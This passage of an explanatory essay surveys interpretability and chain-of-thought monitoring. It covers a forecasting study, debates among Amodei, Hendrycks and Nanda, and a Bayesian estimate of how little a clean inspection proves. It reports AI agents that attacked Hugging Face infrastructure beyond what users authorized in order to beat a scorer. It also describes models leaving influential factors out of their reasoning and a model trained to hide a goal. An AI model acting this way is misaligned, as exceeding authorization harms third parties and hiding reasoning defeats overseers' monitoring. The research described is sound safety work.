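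Even a perfect reading of the chains of thought would have established only what the agents wrote. The agents' frankness about things that made them look bad is some reason to believe what they wrote. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which an agent trying to look innocent would probably have left out. But such doubts rarely stopped the agents, so a reader who saw this sentence and expected the agent to leave Hugging Face alone would usually have been wrong.

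Investigators could have tested the stated motive by giving fresh copies of the agents full details of the scorer and checking whether they still tried to break in. METR could not do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR's conclusion is therefore a reasonable summary of what the agents wrote, but weaker evidence of what caused the attack.

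OpenAI reports that monitoring this kind of written reasoning has become less reliable in its newest model. *Lie to Me* describes research that distinguishes between reasoning that is easy to monitor and reasoning that is faithful. A model can write nothing false and still leave out the factor a monitor most needs to know about.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on the internal representations that a model can put into words. In the addition study, Claude had features for rough sizes and last digits but mentioned neither when asked how it added the numbers. If researchers knew which representations a model could report, they would have a better idea of which questions it could answer about itself.

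### Training one model to forecast another

Someone who mainly needs to predict what a model will do may not need an explanation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models to forecast how another model would behave after seeing it answer one question. Each forecaster starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it predicts and learns from many examples of that model's reasoning and later behaviour.

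The researchers tried two kinds of forecast:

- **Whether the model will repeat its answer.** If seven out of ten runs answer "true", then six of the nine other runs agree with any one of those seven, so the correct forecast is 0.67.
- **Which parts of the question matter.** If the model answers "true" in all ten runs, but in only three after the researchers delete a sentence, that sentence scores 0.7.

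They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same reasoning but had not been trained on the studied model's behavior. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-2B as rank correlations between the forecasts and the true values.

| Forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model repeats its answer | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
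| Which parts of the question matter | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

The forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power. Levy and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought contains information about future behaviour that someone reading it as ordinary English would miss.

The evidence supports this for only one of the two forecasts. In tests on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, removing the chain of thought from the forecaster's input lowered its score for repeated answers from 0.568 to 0.316. Its score for the parts of the question that mattered hardly changed, from 0.723 to 0.714. The forecaster seems to have based those forecasts almost entirely on the question and answer.

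Levy and colleagues also tested hints like those Chua and Evans had used. The forecaster had to estimate how likely the model was to give a different answer without the hint. The best version of the forecaster scored 0.800, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.768 from reading the question, reasoning and answer alone. Reading them can therefore help judge whether a hint mattered, even when the model's output often doesn't mention the hint's influence.

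A forecaster is also a black box, so a person who trusts it has replaced one network they don't understand with another. That may be acceptable if it keeps passing tests, much as London would accept a medical treatment whose mechanism nobody knows. However, its record covers only the kinds of question researchers have tested it on. When the team trained a forecaster on two sets of questions and tried it on a third, made up of logic problems, its score for repeated answers was 0.005, which is no better than guessing. More training on the third set raised the score to 0.438.

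The method also requires running the model many times and labelling the results automatically. This is easy for answers of "true" or "false" but much harder for an agent's attack on another company. Like persona vectors, it covers only behaviour that somebody chose in advance, so a forecaster of repeated answers would not have helped OpenAI foresee the attack on Hugging Face.

### How much can looking inside deliver?

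Amodei argued for studying the inside of AI models in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He called people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in a passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. He argued that researchers were racing to understand models before the models became extremely powerful, and hoped that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models.

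The addition study supports the first part of Amodei's case. Claude gave the right answer and a convincing explanation, so neither would have made anyone suspicious, and the researchers found out that the explanation was wrong only by looking inside the model. The model with the hidden goal is stronger evidence, because it had been trained not to admit the goal. But the same work makes Amodei's timetable look ambitious. Lindsey and colleagues, who worked for his company, warned that their method would quite likely miss a computation that mattered for safety.

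Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubted the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a society, and that nobody should expect to reduce them to mechanisms a person can understand. They preferred to start with broad patterns in a model's activity.

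Lindsey and colleagues found much of the complexity that Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind. They concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large" graph could describe Claude's mechanisms faithfully, and their diagrams leave most of it out. If adding two numbers takes this much effort to explain, the same method may be hopeless for explaining why an agent attacked a company. The persona features that affect a model's behaviour on many subjects also suggest that broad patterns can be useful when the details are unknown.

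There may still be mechanisms to find. The feature for adding 6 and 9 worked in sums and in journal references, so a researcher who understood it in one place had learned something about the other. A partial explanation can also be useful. The researchers used the Texas features to change Claude's answer to "Sacramento" without understanding most of what else the network was doing.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, took a position between these in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thought the methods were useful but not sufficient, and that developers should combine them with other checks. His view fits the evidence best, mainly because finding a problem is much easier than showing that there isn't one.

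Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous hidden goal, and that inspecting a model's internals reveals such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If an inspection finds nothing, the chance that the model has a dangerous goal falls only from 10% to 7.7%:

0.1 × 0.75 ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077

The quarter is an assumption, because Lindsey and colleagues measured how often their graphs were informative, not how often they would reveal a hidden goal. But they similarly concluded that using their present methods and finding no problems would be only modest evidence of safety.

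A second check that catches half of such goals would bring the chance down to 4%, if it doesn't tend to miss the same ones as the first. Reading the chain of thought could be that check for some models, but it would add little if a model had learned to leave its goal out of the chain of thought. To judge whether that was likely, a developer would need to know how the model was trained.
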